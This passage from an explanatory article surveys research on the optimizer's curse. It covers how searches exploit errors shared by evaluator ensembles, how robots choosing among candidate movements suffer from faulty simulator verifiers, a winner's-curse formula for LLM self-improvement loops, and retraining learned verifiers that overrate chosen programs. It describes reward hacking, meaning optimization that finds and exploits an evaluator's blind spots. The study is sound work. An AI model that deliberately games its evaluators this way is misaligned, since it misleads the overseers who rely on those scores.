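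*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates two kinds of shared error. When every model overrates all answers to a question by the same amount, the order of the answers does not change. The search can exploit the other kind, in which every model overrates a feature that only some answers have, and neither averaging the models' scores nor looking for disagreement between them will reveal it. The paper cites Eisenstein and colleagues, who found in 2023 that shared errors survive in real ensembles. Ensembles work better when their members differ before they learn from the preference data, so training several copies of one network on the same judgements is a weak substitute for an independent estimate.

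A Bayesian reward model would go further and shrink uncertain scores towards a prior, but it depends on the same condition. If its prior gives no probability to judges overrating long answers, more judgements will only make it more certain of the wrong scores.

### Robots and faulty simulations

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that choose among candidate movements, testing both random and systematic errors in simulation. The robot's control model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier predicts the result of each in a physics simulator and scores it for progress and safety, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. In one version, the researchers added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the verifier simulated an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. They ran each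 of 60 tasks ten times for each version.

Across all three faulty verifiers, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely with one candidate and 47.0% with 75. With an accurate verifier, the figure rose to 49.8%. A wider search still helped on average, but the errors eliminated about half the benefit and most of the gain in safety. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the accurate one.

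Results on some tasks got much worse with more candidates. In one handover with noisy positions, the rate of safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked such examples because they showed the effect strongly, so the typical decline is smaller, and each example rests on ten runs per setting. A better test reused the same candidates at the same moments, with a rule that rejected every action the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe actions that still passed rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

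They then kept all 75 candidates and tried soft selection at four strengths. The table shows the strength they singled out for each kind of error.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
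| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 runs. If the runs are independent, the difference between two completion rates has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the gains are modest and uncertain. They are probably also a little too high, because the researchers compared four strengths on the same runs and no single strength was best for every error and both measures.

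Changing the weights on safety and progress helped even less reliably. Combined with soft selection, it raised safe completion from 70% to 86% in one group of tasks with an overly responsive arm. Across 57 tasks not used to set the weights, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and results got worse with an arm that responded too weakly.

If the verifier predicted each movement several times, with new random errors in the positions each time, the average would be more accurate, just as averaging several marks for the same exam gives a better estimate. Repeating a simulation that has the wrong arm would give the same wrong answer each time. The random errors therefore lead to the optimizer's curse proper, while with the other two, a wide search finds the places where the simulator is wrong.

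### Checking the winners

AI systems that improve themselves give a clean example of the optimizer's curse. Such a system proposes several changes to itself, measures each one and keeps the best, much as Slingshot AI did with its chatbot's prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how far the measured gain of the best of K changes exceeds its true gain, on average:

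(1 − h²) × σ × κ + c

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected value of the highest of K standard normal draws, which is 0.85 when K is 3. The term c is the average error shared by all the candidates, which is zero if each round uses fresh test questions. If σ is 2 percentage points, h² is 0.25 and c is zero, the best-scoring of three changes looks, on average, 1.3 points better than it is.

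Accepting a change only when its measured gain is positive can make the bias worse. If a change's true effect is a loss of one standard deviation of the noise, the system will still accept it about one time in six. When it does, the measured gain exceeds the true one by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations.

A new test of the chosen change would correct the forecast but not improve the choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* makes this criticism of corrections that only adjust the estimate. The test results can still improve later choices if the developers use them to retrain the reward model.

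Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit of doing this repeatedly. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

The researchers attribute the gain's dependence on β mainly to systematic failures on unfamiliar answers. Retraining does not reduce the loss they attribute to selected noise, because each new reward model brings new noise.

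*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested this on a small scale with computer programs, which can be checked by running them. Choosing programs by their actual results raised their average score steadily, to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. When a learned verifier chose the programs, the scores it assigned kept rising, but the true score of its choices peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104.

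In each of ten further rounds, the learned verifier picked its top 32 programs out of 512. In one version, the researchers ran those 32 programs and retrained the verifier on the results, so the new data came from the programs it was most likely to have overrated. The true score of its choices rose from 0.154 to 0.306 with retraining and fell to 0.125 without it.
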